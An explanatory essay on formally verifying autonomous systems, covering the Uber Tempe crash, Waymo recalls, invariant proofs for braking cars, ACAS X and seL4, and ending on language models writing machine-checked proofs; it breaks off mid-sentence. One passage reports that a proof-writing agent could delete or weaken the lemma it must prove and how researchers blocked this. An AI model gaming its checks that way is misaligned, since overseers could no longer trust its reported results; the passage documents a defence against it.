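# Verifying safe behaviour of autonomous systems in an open world, and when they should ask for help

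## What it means to verify a range of behaviour in an open world

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to achieve goals people set, with little human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, undersea survey vehicles and programs that trade shares. Because the actions aren't listed in advance, engineers can't inspect them one at a time and have to establish something about every action the system might choose. Formal verification tries to do this by mathematical proof. But a proof about behaviour needs a description of the surroundings, and a car's surroundings contain things that the description leaves out.

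On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software was travelling at 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg began to push a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed from the car's data. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent and that it could not prevent one by braking within its design limits. From that point the design relied on the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and she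 died at the scene.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to investigators quoted by Fortune (2019). Streetsblog USA (2019) quoted a further finding that the software could not predict her path correctly while its classification of her kept changing.

Jaywalking, which the designers "never considered", was missing from the software's description of the road, but that does not mean nobody at Uber knew about it. The NTSB faulted the company for how it handled an "anticipated" risk, the known limits of unfinished software. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Better software has not solved the problem of missing cases. *Waymo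 is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the driverless taxis that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is putting into 15 US cities keep meeting situations their software is not prepared for.

### What a proof covers

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) sets out the consensus of a working group from industry, universities and government. It distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones. An automated system, such as a robot on an assembly line, may run unsupervised, and even intelligently, but the factory controls everything it can encounter, so engineers can predict its behaviour, including its decisions. An autonomous system makes its own decisions in complex, unpredictable surroundings, and it need not be intelligent. By this test, a robot arm that is automated behind a factory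 fence would be autonomous in somebody's kitchen.

To prove anything about an autonomous system, engineers need a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Leahy and colleagues give the simple example that a car must stop at least ten feet away when it sees a pedestrian. Engineers also need an *environment model*, the mathematical description of the surroundings that the proof relies on. It defines which kinds of object exist, how they can move and what the sensors can detect. The *safe range* is the set of behaviours the system may choose from, all of which meet the safety specification. For example, a car that comes up behind a parked van might overtake or wait. Its designers don't need to know which it will do, as long as both choices are in the safe range.

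Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For a whole range of behaviour R, the same idea becomes

for every environment *e* that satisfies φ, and every behaviour *b* in R: carrying out *b* in *e* satisfies ψ.

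A proof is attractive because it covers every environment and every behaviour in question, while testing only samples them. Leahy and colleagues point out that autonomous systems meet too wide a variety of situations to test exhaustively. Their example is a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To confirm that figure on real roads, a company would have to run unverified cars for a very long time.

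But the theorem is conditional, so it gives no information about environments in which φ is false. This matters less for ordinary software, because programmers define its correctness against a fixed, known model of the machine. On that basis, as Russell and colleagues note, researchers have checked a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, against a formal specification. A robot's designers, however, know its environment only in part.

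The car industry writes down part of φ as the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, such as the type of road or the time of day. A stated condition can still be false. Suppose someone had proved the Uber software safe on the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Four signs on the median supported that assumption by prohibiting crossing and directing people to the crosswalk. But the median also had a decorative brick path across it, which the NTSB found looked like a walkway. After the crash, the city replaced the path with rocks. Changing the road is one way to fix a false assumption, but a car company can seldom do that.

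### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification is the right one. Russell and colleagues call the second property validity, and express the distinction as "Did I build the system right?" versus "Did I build the right system?"

They describe two ways in which a verified system can still turn out badly. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, so that the behaviour breaks the requirement, or the behaviour may meet the requirement but not be what anyone wanted. Their example of the latter, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again endlessly. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. The two faults can also combine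 when a requirement is harmful only if φ is false. For example, keeping strictly to the marked lane is good driving unless the lane leads into a river.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then moved off before the lights went out. Waymo added in the same passage that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If that feature contributed to the fault, as the passage suggests, a sensible requirement conflicted with a more important one, and proving that the car met the first would not have revealed the conflict.

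It can be hard to tell a bad specification from a false assumption, even after the event. Waymo's cars also drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Wrong priorities are a fault in the specification, while failing to recognise the zone means the car's model of the road was wrong. These faults need different remedies, and the "and/or" doesn't make clear how much of each Waymo needed.

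Validation cannot be done by formal proof. Russell and colleagues observe that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

They also mention that engineers can avoid the difficulty of modelling the environment by proving only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The Tempe crash shows the limits of such a proof. A flawless proof that the car's decision software obeys the rule about stopping for pedestrians would have held throughout the 5.6 seconds, because the software never registered a pedestrian and so the rule never applied. Leahy and colleagues describe the underlying problem in general terms. Whether a system meets a requirement about pedestrians depends on what it perceives, then what it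 decides, then how it carries out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify any one of these levels, but combining the results into a claim about the car on the street is much harder.

### Closed and open worlds

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, named this difficulty in his 2008 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. His contribution is easier to understand in light of the *closed-world assumption*, the convention of treating any statement not known to be true as false. This convention works well for an airline's own timetable, because if the database lists no 3 a.m. flight to Oslo, the airline doesn't run one.

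The same convention is dangerous on a street. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes one recall that followed a collision where a police officer had been directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A program that treats "no officer in view" as "no officer" makes the closed-world assumption, whether or not this car's program worked that way.

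In logic, an open world is one in which a statement may be true whether or not any particular observer knows it. A program built on that principle would still treat "an officer is directing traffic" as possibly true after losing sight of the officer. Horvitz (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, used the term more broadly, arguing that a system should assume that its representations and inferences are incomplete, as well as its list of truth values. The system may have no way to express the statement that matters, or it may have all the relevant facts but lack the time or the method to draw the conclusion.

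A missing variable is a worse problem for a proof than an unknown value. Suppose the environment model describes a road by the variables *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. In a closed world, the program assumes a definite value for each. In the logician's open world, some values are unknown, but an engineer can still prove the requirement for every combination of values that might be the true one. In Horvitz's open world, the outcome also depends on some *y* for which the model has no variable. A proof over every combination of the *x*'s is then exhaustive within the model and formally correct, but it doesn't account for the effect of *y*.

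### Kinds of not knowing

Some uncertainty comes from chance. A car's stopping distance on a wet road varies from one stop to the next. More study would not remove that variation, but an engineer who has measured it can attach probabilities to it and build in a margin. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more information would reduce it. Waymo's cars faced this kind of uncertainty when they met standing water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, and slow down without stopping. The water has a definite depth at that moment, and measuring it would remove the uncertainty about how deep it is.

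The depth of the water is a *known unknown*, because a designer can give it a variable, reason about the worst case and require the car to stop. Herzberg's crossing was an *unknown unknown* for the software, because the design did not allow for it. The label depends on whose knowledge we mean, since any human driver would have known that a person might cross midblock. Leahy and colleagues expect unknown unknowns especially when people deploy a system in a setting it was not designed for, when the surroundings change over time, and when the system itself changes them.

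The last of these is easy to overlook, as a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they sometimes ask the company for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but that so many requests for confirmation arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. This is Waymo's own account, and the company has an interest in stressing how unusual the event was. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that an approach which treats each vehicle as independent may have trouble clearing the resulting gridlock. Even an accurate model of one car in ordinary traffic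 leaves out what happens when many copies of that car are waiting for answers on the same street. The outage also suggests that a stationary car is not always inside the safe range.

### How the question arose

As AAAI president, Horvitz set up a panel of AI researchers on the long-term future of the field. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were. Its members still agreed on the value of research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to minimise unexpected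 outcomes. A separate subgroup on nearer-term problems asked for smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control, and for machines better able to explain their goals and uncertainties.

In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) listed good behaviour in unforeseen situations among the open technical challenges. They suggested that it may require self-monitoring, in which a second process watches the system's actions and intervenes or raises an alert when they depart from the designers' intentions. They also discussed a passenger who tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. If the car followed this instruction literally, it might drive at 125 mph. They argued that such a system has to work out what people intend and when to stop and "ask for directions".

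Russell and colleagues wrote their research priorities in the same year, with input from a conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter. Russell and colleagues quoted the AAAI panel's sentence about verifying the range of behaviours, including its scepticism, but placed it in a section on keeping control of very capable systems. Their case for the research did not depend on a confident forecast either. They argued that any non-negligible chance of very capable AI justifies a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire that will probably never happen.

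### The two halves of the problem

One half of the problem is to prove that every behaviour the system may choose stays within the safe range for as long as φ holds. This is a task for mathematics and engineering, and it is difficult because of its scale and because it needs a model that is both tractable and faithful.

The other half covers cases where φ may be false. The system has to notice that its knowledge may not cover the current case, then do something still acceptable, which will often mean asking a person. Both steps can fail. A component that checks φ during operation can check only the conditions people wrote into it, and Horvitz's open world contains relevant things they left out. Asking works only if the person has enough time to understand the question and answer it. The operator in Tempe had 1.2 seconds after the design began relying on her, and in San Francisco the questions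 arrived faster than they could be answered.

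## Proving that every permitted action is safe

The software in an autonomous car changes often, and any part that learns also changes with experience, so a proof about one exact version would soon be out of date. Engineers can instead prove safety for a model in which the controller may take any action that passes a stated test. The proof covers every controller that takes only such actions, however it chooses among them. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, and they point out that engineers who later fit a better sensor or a faster algorithm don't necessarily have to verify the robot again.

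Such a proof depends on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. For a car, the invariant could be "the car still has room to stop". "No collision so far" is too weak, because a car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from a wall satisfies it but can no longer avoid a crash. A suitable invariant also defines the safe range, because in each state the permitted actions are those that keep the invariant true.

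### Decisions and motion in one model

A car's computer makes decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously. A model that combines the two is a *hybrid system*. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a fault that shows why engineers need to model both. A driverless car's steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and a separate safety system braked hard when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray, the safety system slowed it, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit. The car could stutter in the middle of an intersection, although each component was simple and did its own job.

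André Platzer, a computer scientist, developed *differential dynamic logic* for stating and proving claims about hybrid systems. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains its central notation, [α]P, which means that P is true after every possible run of the program α. The program can contain free choices, and differential equations for the motion. For a car at a distance *g* from a stationary obstacle, with speed *v* and braking power *B*, the safety claim looks like this:

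*g* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*) → [(((test; accelerate) ∪ brake); drive)*] *g* ≥ 0

The formula means that if the gap is at least the braking distance at the start, the car never passes the obstacle, whatever the controller chooses. The symbol ∪ marks a free choice between accelerating, which the model allows only if the test passes, and braking, which it always allows. The star means the cycle can repeat any number of times. "Drive" can last for any length of time up to the interval between decisions, so the claim covers every moment of the journey.

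The model allows braking without a test so that every state has at least one permitted action. In this logic, a failed test ends the run, and [α]P does not cover runs that end that way. If a state had no permitted action, the safety claim would be true there only because nothing could happen next.

Platzer's group built a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, that checks proofs in this logic. It breaks a claim about a large program into claims about its parts. For example, a claim about "accelerate or brake" becomes one claim about accelerating and another about braking. Eventually only statements of real-number arithmetic remain. Fulton and Platzer note in *Safe AI for CPS* that people often have to guide the process, because no algorithm can settle every claim in this logic.

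A bad suggestion from a person or the automation can make a proof fail, but it can't produce a false theorem as long as the prover's core is correct. In KeYmaera X, this core has about 2,000 lines of code. In its predecessor, KeYmaera, the correctness of an answer depended on about 66,000 lines, according to Creighton's interview with Platzer in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018). However, the core doesn't cover the final arithmetic, which KeYmaera X passes to outside programs, Mathematica or Z3. Users can have the prover check a certificate instead of trusting these programs, but Platzer concedes that this works in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

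### A car approaching an obstacle

Fulton and Platzer use a car on a straight road as their example. Suppose it is travelling at *v* = 20 m/s, can accelerate at up to *A* = 2 m/s² and brake at *B* = 5 m/s², and makes a decision every *e* = 0.5 seconds.

Stopping from 20 m/s takes *v*²/(2*B*) = 40 m, and the invariant is that the gap is at least the current stopping distance. But a gap of 40 m isn't enough to permit acceleration, because the controller won't get another chance to brake for half a second. In that time the car covers *ev* + *Ae*²/2 = 10.25 m and reaches *v* + *Ae* = 21 m/s. It then needs (*v* + *Ae*)²/(2*B*) = 44.1 m to stop, which makes 54.35 m in all. Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the test as one formula:

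*g* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*Ae*²/2 + *ev*)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 40 + 1.4 × 10.25 = 54.35 m.

The proof that the test is good enough uses induction over the decisions. The invariant holds at the start by assumption, and it implies safety because a stopping distance is never negative. The remaining part is the induction step, which shows that if the invariant holds before a cycle, it still holds afterwards.

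Suppose the car brakes for a time *t*. Its speed falls to *v* − *Bt*, and the gap shrinks by *vt* − *Bt*²/2. The new stopping distance is

(*v* − *Bt*)²/(2*B*) = *v*²/(2*B*) − (*vt* − *Bt*²/2),

so it has shrunk by exactly the same amount, and a gap that was long enough is still long enough.

Suppose instead that the test passes and the car accelerates for a time *t*. The gap shrinks by *vt* + *At*²/2 while the stopping distance grows to (*v* + *At*)²/(2*B*). The invariant still holds if

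*g* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*At*²/2 + *vt*).

The right-hand side increases with *t*, so the worst case is *t* = *e*, and that is the test the car has already passed.

This argument covers a journey of any length and any pattern of choices. For example, at 20 m/s with a 50 m gap, the car has to brake. After 1.5 seconds of braking it has slowed to 12.5 m/s with 25.6 m left, and the test now allows it to accelerate. One controller might accelerate while a more cautious one keeps braking, and the same proof covers both. In the worst case the car stops just touching the obstacle. Fulton and Platzer rule this out by requiring the gap to be strictly greater than the limit.

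They also allow for an unpredictable disturbance, such as one caused by a slope, that can change the car's acceleration by as much as *d*. The test then replaces *A* with *A* + *d* and *B* with *B* − *d*. If *d* is 0.5 m/s², the gap required at 20 m/s grows to about 60.5 m. The proof covers every disturbance within the bound, however unlikely, because one that occurs only 5% of the time may still occur at some point on a long drive.

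### The same car on ice

Now suppose that the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², while its software still assumes 5. The car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 54.35 m from the obstacle. The test passes, and the controller accelerates for half a second. At 21 m/s, with 44.1 m left, it begins to brake, and it hits the obstacle at

√(21² − 2 × 2 × 44.1) ≈ 16.3 m/s,

or nearly 60 km/h.

The proof is correct, and the theorem applies to ice because it holds for every positive value of *B*, but somebody entered the wrong value. With *B* = 2, the test requires 120.5 m. Engineers could use that value all year round, but the car would then require more than twice the gap it needs on a dry road, and it would still crash on ice that allowed only 1 m/s². Monitors derived from such proofs can detect that the car isn't slowing as the model predicts, but in this example only after it has started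 braking on the ice.

### When the obstacle moves

A moving obstacle complicates both the calculation and the specification. In the dry-road example, the car may take 4.7 seconds to stop, accelerating for half a second and then braking for 4.2 seconds. If a pedestrian may be walking towards it at up to 2 m/s, the car needs another 9.4 m of clearance. But no amount of clearance prevents the pedestrian from walking into the car once it has stopped.

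Mitsch and colleagues therefore had to decide which collisions count against the robot. Under *passive safety*, the robot must never be moving when a collision occurs, but it may stop where others can't avoid hitting it. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. To prove passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues needed to assume only an upper limit on the obstacles' speed. To prove passive friendly safety, they also had to assume how hard an obstacle can brake and how quickly it reacts.

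They also proved that a robot following their rules can still reach its goal and pass through intersections. This matters because a robot that never moves satisfies passive safety. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example of rules that could nearly immobilise a vehicle. Under Singapore's driving handbooks, drivers must keep a metre from a parked vehicle and must not cross a solid double white line. A driverless car that treats both rules as absolute can only wait if it is behind a badly parked car on a narrow road.

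### Reachable sets and barrier functions

For the car, the invariant comes from school physics. For more complicated machines, engineers often have to compute it.

One way is to compute a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system can get to within a given time, under any permitted action and any disturbance within the stated bounds. Software usually computes a somewhat larger set that is sure to contain the true one. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the system is safe for that long. To remove the time limit, engineers look for a set *S* such that, from any state in *S*, every permitted action returns the system to *S* by the next decision without taking it through an unsafe state. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) proves in differential dynamic logic that such a set guarantees safety for an unlimited time. The reasoning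 is the same as in the car's induction step, but *S* can have a shape too complex for a short formula.

A *barrier function* gives each state a number *h*, which is negative in every unsafe state. Engineers permit only actions that keep *h* from falling faster than some fixed multiple *k* of its current value:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the car, *h* can be the spare distance, *g* − *v*²/(2*B*). Under an acceleration *a* this changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *a*/*B*), and the condition becomes

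*a* ≤ *B*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

The car may accelerate when it has plenty of spare distance, and it must brake at full power when it has none. The formula assumes that the controller can adjust the brakes continuously, so a car that decides only twice a second needs an extra margin.

The computation these methods require depends heavily on how many variables describe the system. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, such as position and speed, but a trillion for six. Hellwig and colleagues report that computation grows exponentially with the number of variables both for Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which finds safe sets by solving a partial differential equation, and for constructing a barrier function from simulations. Engineers can avoid this exponential growth by restricting *h* to certain polynomials, but the optimisation problem still grows too quickly for large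 systems.

Many methods that track a simple shape as it moves through the state space need much less computation, and the amount grows only polynomially, but they are more cautious. An ellipsoid is quick to compute with, but it fits the true safe set poorly, so the system has to treat many safe states as forbidden. A shape with flat sides can fit more closely but takes longer to compute.

### The ACAS X aircraft system

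ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed the one that large passenger aircraft must carry. It advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. Its designers estimated how aircraft are likely to move and used an optimisation program to compute a table of scores for every advisory in each situation, rather than writing rules for choosing the advice. The scores heavily penalise a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and slightly penalise disturbing the pilot.

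The table was too large to verify directly. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) instead gives a *safe region* for each advisory, which is the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision. For example, if the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the lowest compliant path is a curve followed by a straight climb at that rate. The other aircraft is safe if it always stays below or to the side of a protective zone moving along this path. In the model, the system may issue any advisory whose safe region contains the current situation, and the pilot may comply in any way the advisory allows. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that no near collision can follow.

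They then compared the safe regions with the advice in the table. Seven variables describe each situation, and although none takes more than 187 values, there are 648,591,384,375 combinations. If pilots respond after three seconds, the table gave advice outside the safe region in 2.3% of these situations, about 15 billion, although another advisory would have been inside its own region. The other 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory was inside its safe region, so it is not a safety rate. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts these separately in a comparison of some 196 billion situations. There were between 10 and 14 billion, depending on the assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration.

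In one of the worst cases, the advice created the danger. The pilot was climbing and would have passed the other aircraft's altitude without trouble. The table's advice was not to climb, and a pilot who obeyed would have levelled off into a near collision some 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues report that the main cause was poor timing estimates in the table, and that the designers began to improve them. Such faults could also be found without formal methods. The later paper describes a very similar encounter that the ACAS X team had found independently by simulation.

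Many of the other cases were less serious, because ACAS X deliberately delays strong advice and can correct itself later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the near collision. Far fewer situations failed this test, between 32 and 899 million depending on the assumptions, and they gave the designers test encounters based on these failures.

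The theorem assumes that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course, that the other aircraft also keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the system knows all positions and speeds exactly. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight course by noting that most planes fly straight most of the time, but a pilot who sees another aircraft coming may well turn. The proof covers the safe regions, not ACAS X as a whole. They call their eight-day comparison a thorough test rather than a verification because in flight ACAS X interpolates between the situations in the table, and they did not check the interpolated values.

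### Towards larger systems

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes one of these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre. It uses KeYmaera X to prove regions safe in that case.

People had to invent the tests in the car and aircraft models, and other researchers are trying to reduce this work. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that takes a model with blanks where the tests belong and fills them with conditions that guarantee safety while forbidding as little as possible.

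Jeannin and colleagues had to define each safe region twice, because the definition that made the proof simpler took too long to evaluate in an aircraft. That definition refers to all future times. The other splits the region into cases that a computer can check quickly, and they proved the two equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair as a case study for a more general method, in which engineers restructure a verified model through steps that each have their own proof. This would matter for large systems, whose models change often during development.

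Hellwig and colleagues address the problem of handling many variables. The fastest programs for computing reachable sets use *zonotopes*, symmetrical flat-sided shapes formed by adding line segments together. These programs round their numbers, and nobody has formally verified any of them. KeYmaera X is rigorous, but its general method for arithmetic is too slow for zonotopes with the usual ten to twenty segments. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use a fast program to compute the safe set and a numerical solver to find a certificate that one zonotope lies inside another. KeYmaera X only has to check the certificate, which takes much less work than finding it.

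The paper describes its result as scalable but tests it on only two systems, a sliding mass and a simplified jet engine, each with two state variables. It also checks by eye that the computed shapes fit inside one another, although its own theorem provides a way to prove this. The method may well work for a vehicle with a dozen variables, but these examples are too small to establish that.

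## What can be proved about programs, decision rules and neural networks

The proofs in the previous section are about models of cars and aircraft. A real car runs a program, and those proofs don't guarantee that the program behaves like the controller in the model. The car may also have a separate component that decides what to do next, and it almost certainly uses neural networks to recognise its surroundings. Engineers can prove something about each, but what they can prove and what they have to leave out vary a good deal.

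### Programs

A proof about a program shows that if the inputs satisfy a precondition, the result satisfies a postcondition. For a program that sorts a list, the postcondition has to require that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the postcondition.

seL4, the verified operating-system kernel that Russell and colleagues mentioned, is a much larger example. A kernel controls the hardware and decides how much memory each program may use. Its developers used a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C code does what the specification allows and nothing else. For some versions of the kernel they also proved that the machine code matches the C code, and that no program can change another's data without authorisation. *seL4*, an early paper on the project,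 still had to assume that the compiler was correct, but the proof about machine code removes that assumption.

A car company could use such a kernel to run its entertainment and braking software on one computer. The company would know that a fault in the entertainment software can't overwrite the braking software's memory, but not whether the braking software brakes at the right time.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers did not prove. The main assumptions are:

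- The hand-written assembly code is correct. On ARM processors there are about 340 lines of it.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
- The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. The developers know this is false, because the model leaves out timing, so their proof of confidentiality covers only the channels in the model.

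One further step, about how the kernel itself uses virtual memory, relies partly on the developers having found all the necessary conditions by hand. They also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly, but they consider errors in either much less likely.

This is a long list, but it is far easier to inspect than thousands of lines of code. It also predicts fairly well where faults turn up. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. These are the project's own figures, but independent tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, gave a similar result. Researchers spent about six CPU-years testing it, and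 in early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in their study in which they found no bugs that produced wrong code.

seL4's developers still test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they intended. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 isn't enough to get a verified system. Some configurations have no proof, and the existing proofs apply only if designers set the system up correctly. If a designer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory, each is authorised to change the other's, so the theorem about unauthorised changes doesn't cover those changes.

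### Proofs written by language models

Few programs have a proof like seL4's, mainly because writing one takes experts a great deal of time. Language models are well suited to this work because a proof checker, like the core of KeYmaera X, rejects their mistakes.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof that it meets the specification. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. At least one of the nine succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write out more of the proof itself. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

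The same paper also reports a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year on an older test called DafnyBench. The 68% is the score of the best model of June 2024, while the 96% combines the successes of several later models, the best of which reached 89%. The task is also narrower, because, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, the models receive an existing program and only have to restore the missing hints that the checker needs.

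Models have since written much longer proofs. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs that terminate. The work took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related stage, but the model had their proof as a template. People guided the model and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof. The model also found a counterexample showing that the template's method for programs that run forever would not work for this stage.

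Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed people from the process. They took Iris, a large library for reasoning about programs that share memory, and deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules, leaving the statements in place. Claude Opus 4.7, running as a coding agent without internet access, had to prove each lemma again. When the checker rejected a proof, the agent received the line that failed, the error message and the remaining goal, and could retry up to 30 times.

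It proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

An agent that can edit the file can delete or weaken the lemma it is supposed to prove, and the checker alone would not have caught this. Kan and colleagues therefore added a check that each lemma was still there and unaltered, and they blocked commands that make the checker accept a statement without proof.

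Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues reply that the model's proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial ones. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into Lean, and it proved them all. But proofs of the corresponding results already existed in Coq, the system Iris was written for, so the model may still have seen the ideas in training.

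I think a bigger limitation is that human experts had already chosen the definitions and split the theory into lemmas, each provable from what came before. A reader who saw only the headline figure could easily miss this.

 

Results on one library may also not carry over to another. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), published a few months earlier, describes a theorem from seL4 that human experts prove in three steps. Two reasoning models recognised the theorem's source but could not correctly apply *wp*, a specialised step the proof needs. Kan and colleagues did not test their agent on seL4.

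### Why cheaper proofs don't supply a specification

An agent can search for a proof by trial and error because a proof checker determines whether each attempt is correct. No comparable check exists for specifications. A compiler can reject a badly formed specification, but it can't detect that somebody wrote "at most ten" when they meant "at least ten". *Intent Formalization* (2026) concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, and that researchers need ways to consult the user that take little effort, for example by showing them test cases.

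*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) defines a faithful specification as one that accepts exactly the behaviour the informal description allows. A specification that is too strong rejects correct programs, while one that is too weak lets the checker certify wrong ones, such as a sorting program that returns an empty list. Being too weak is worse, because the user sees a successful proof.

Weak specifications are common. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested models on real software problems described in ordinary language. Only 56% of the specifications the models wrote passed an audit designed to find faults. The most common fault was constraining only part of the required behaviour.

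A specification also has to describe how the rest of the world will use the program. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses tools that take this description from existing tests of a software library. If the test calls the library's functions in one order, the proof covers only that order, although other programs may be allowed to call them in many others. No document defines what can happen on a street in the way that a library's documentation defines its permitted uses.

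### Decision rules

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed a way to verify decisions without modelling the street. They consider systems in which a *rational agent* makes the high-level choices. A rational agent is a program that explicitly stores its goals, its plans and its beliefs (statements it treats as true). One of their plans applies when the agent's goal is to eat and it believes that it has money but no food. The agent then goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats. Engineers can look up which beliefs and goals led to any action.

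The agent leaves the details of movement to ordinary control software. In an unmanned aircraft, for instance, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent also receives reports, such as whether a value has crossed a threshold, instead of raw sensor readings. This keeps the number of possible situations small enough for *model checking*, in which a program explores every possible run of the agent and identifies any that breaks a requirement.

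The method has three steps, which Fisher and colleagues illustrate with a robot searching for survivors after an earthquake:

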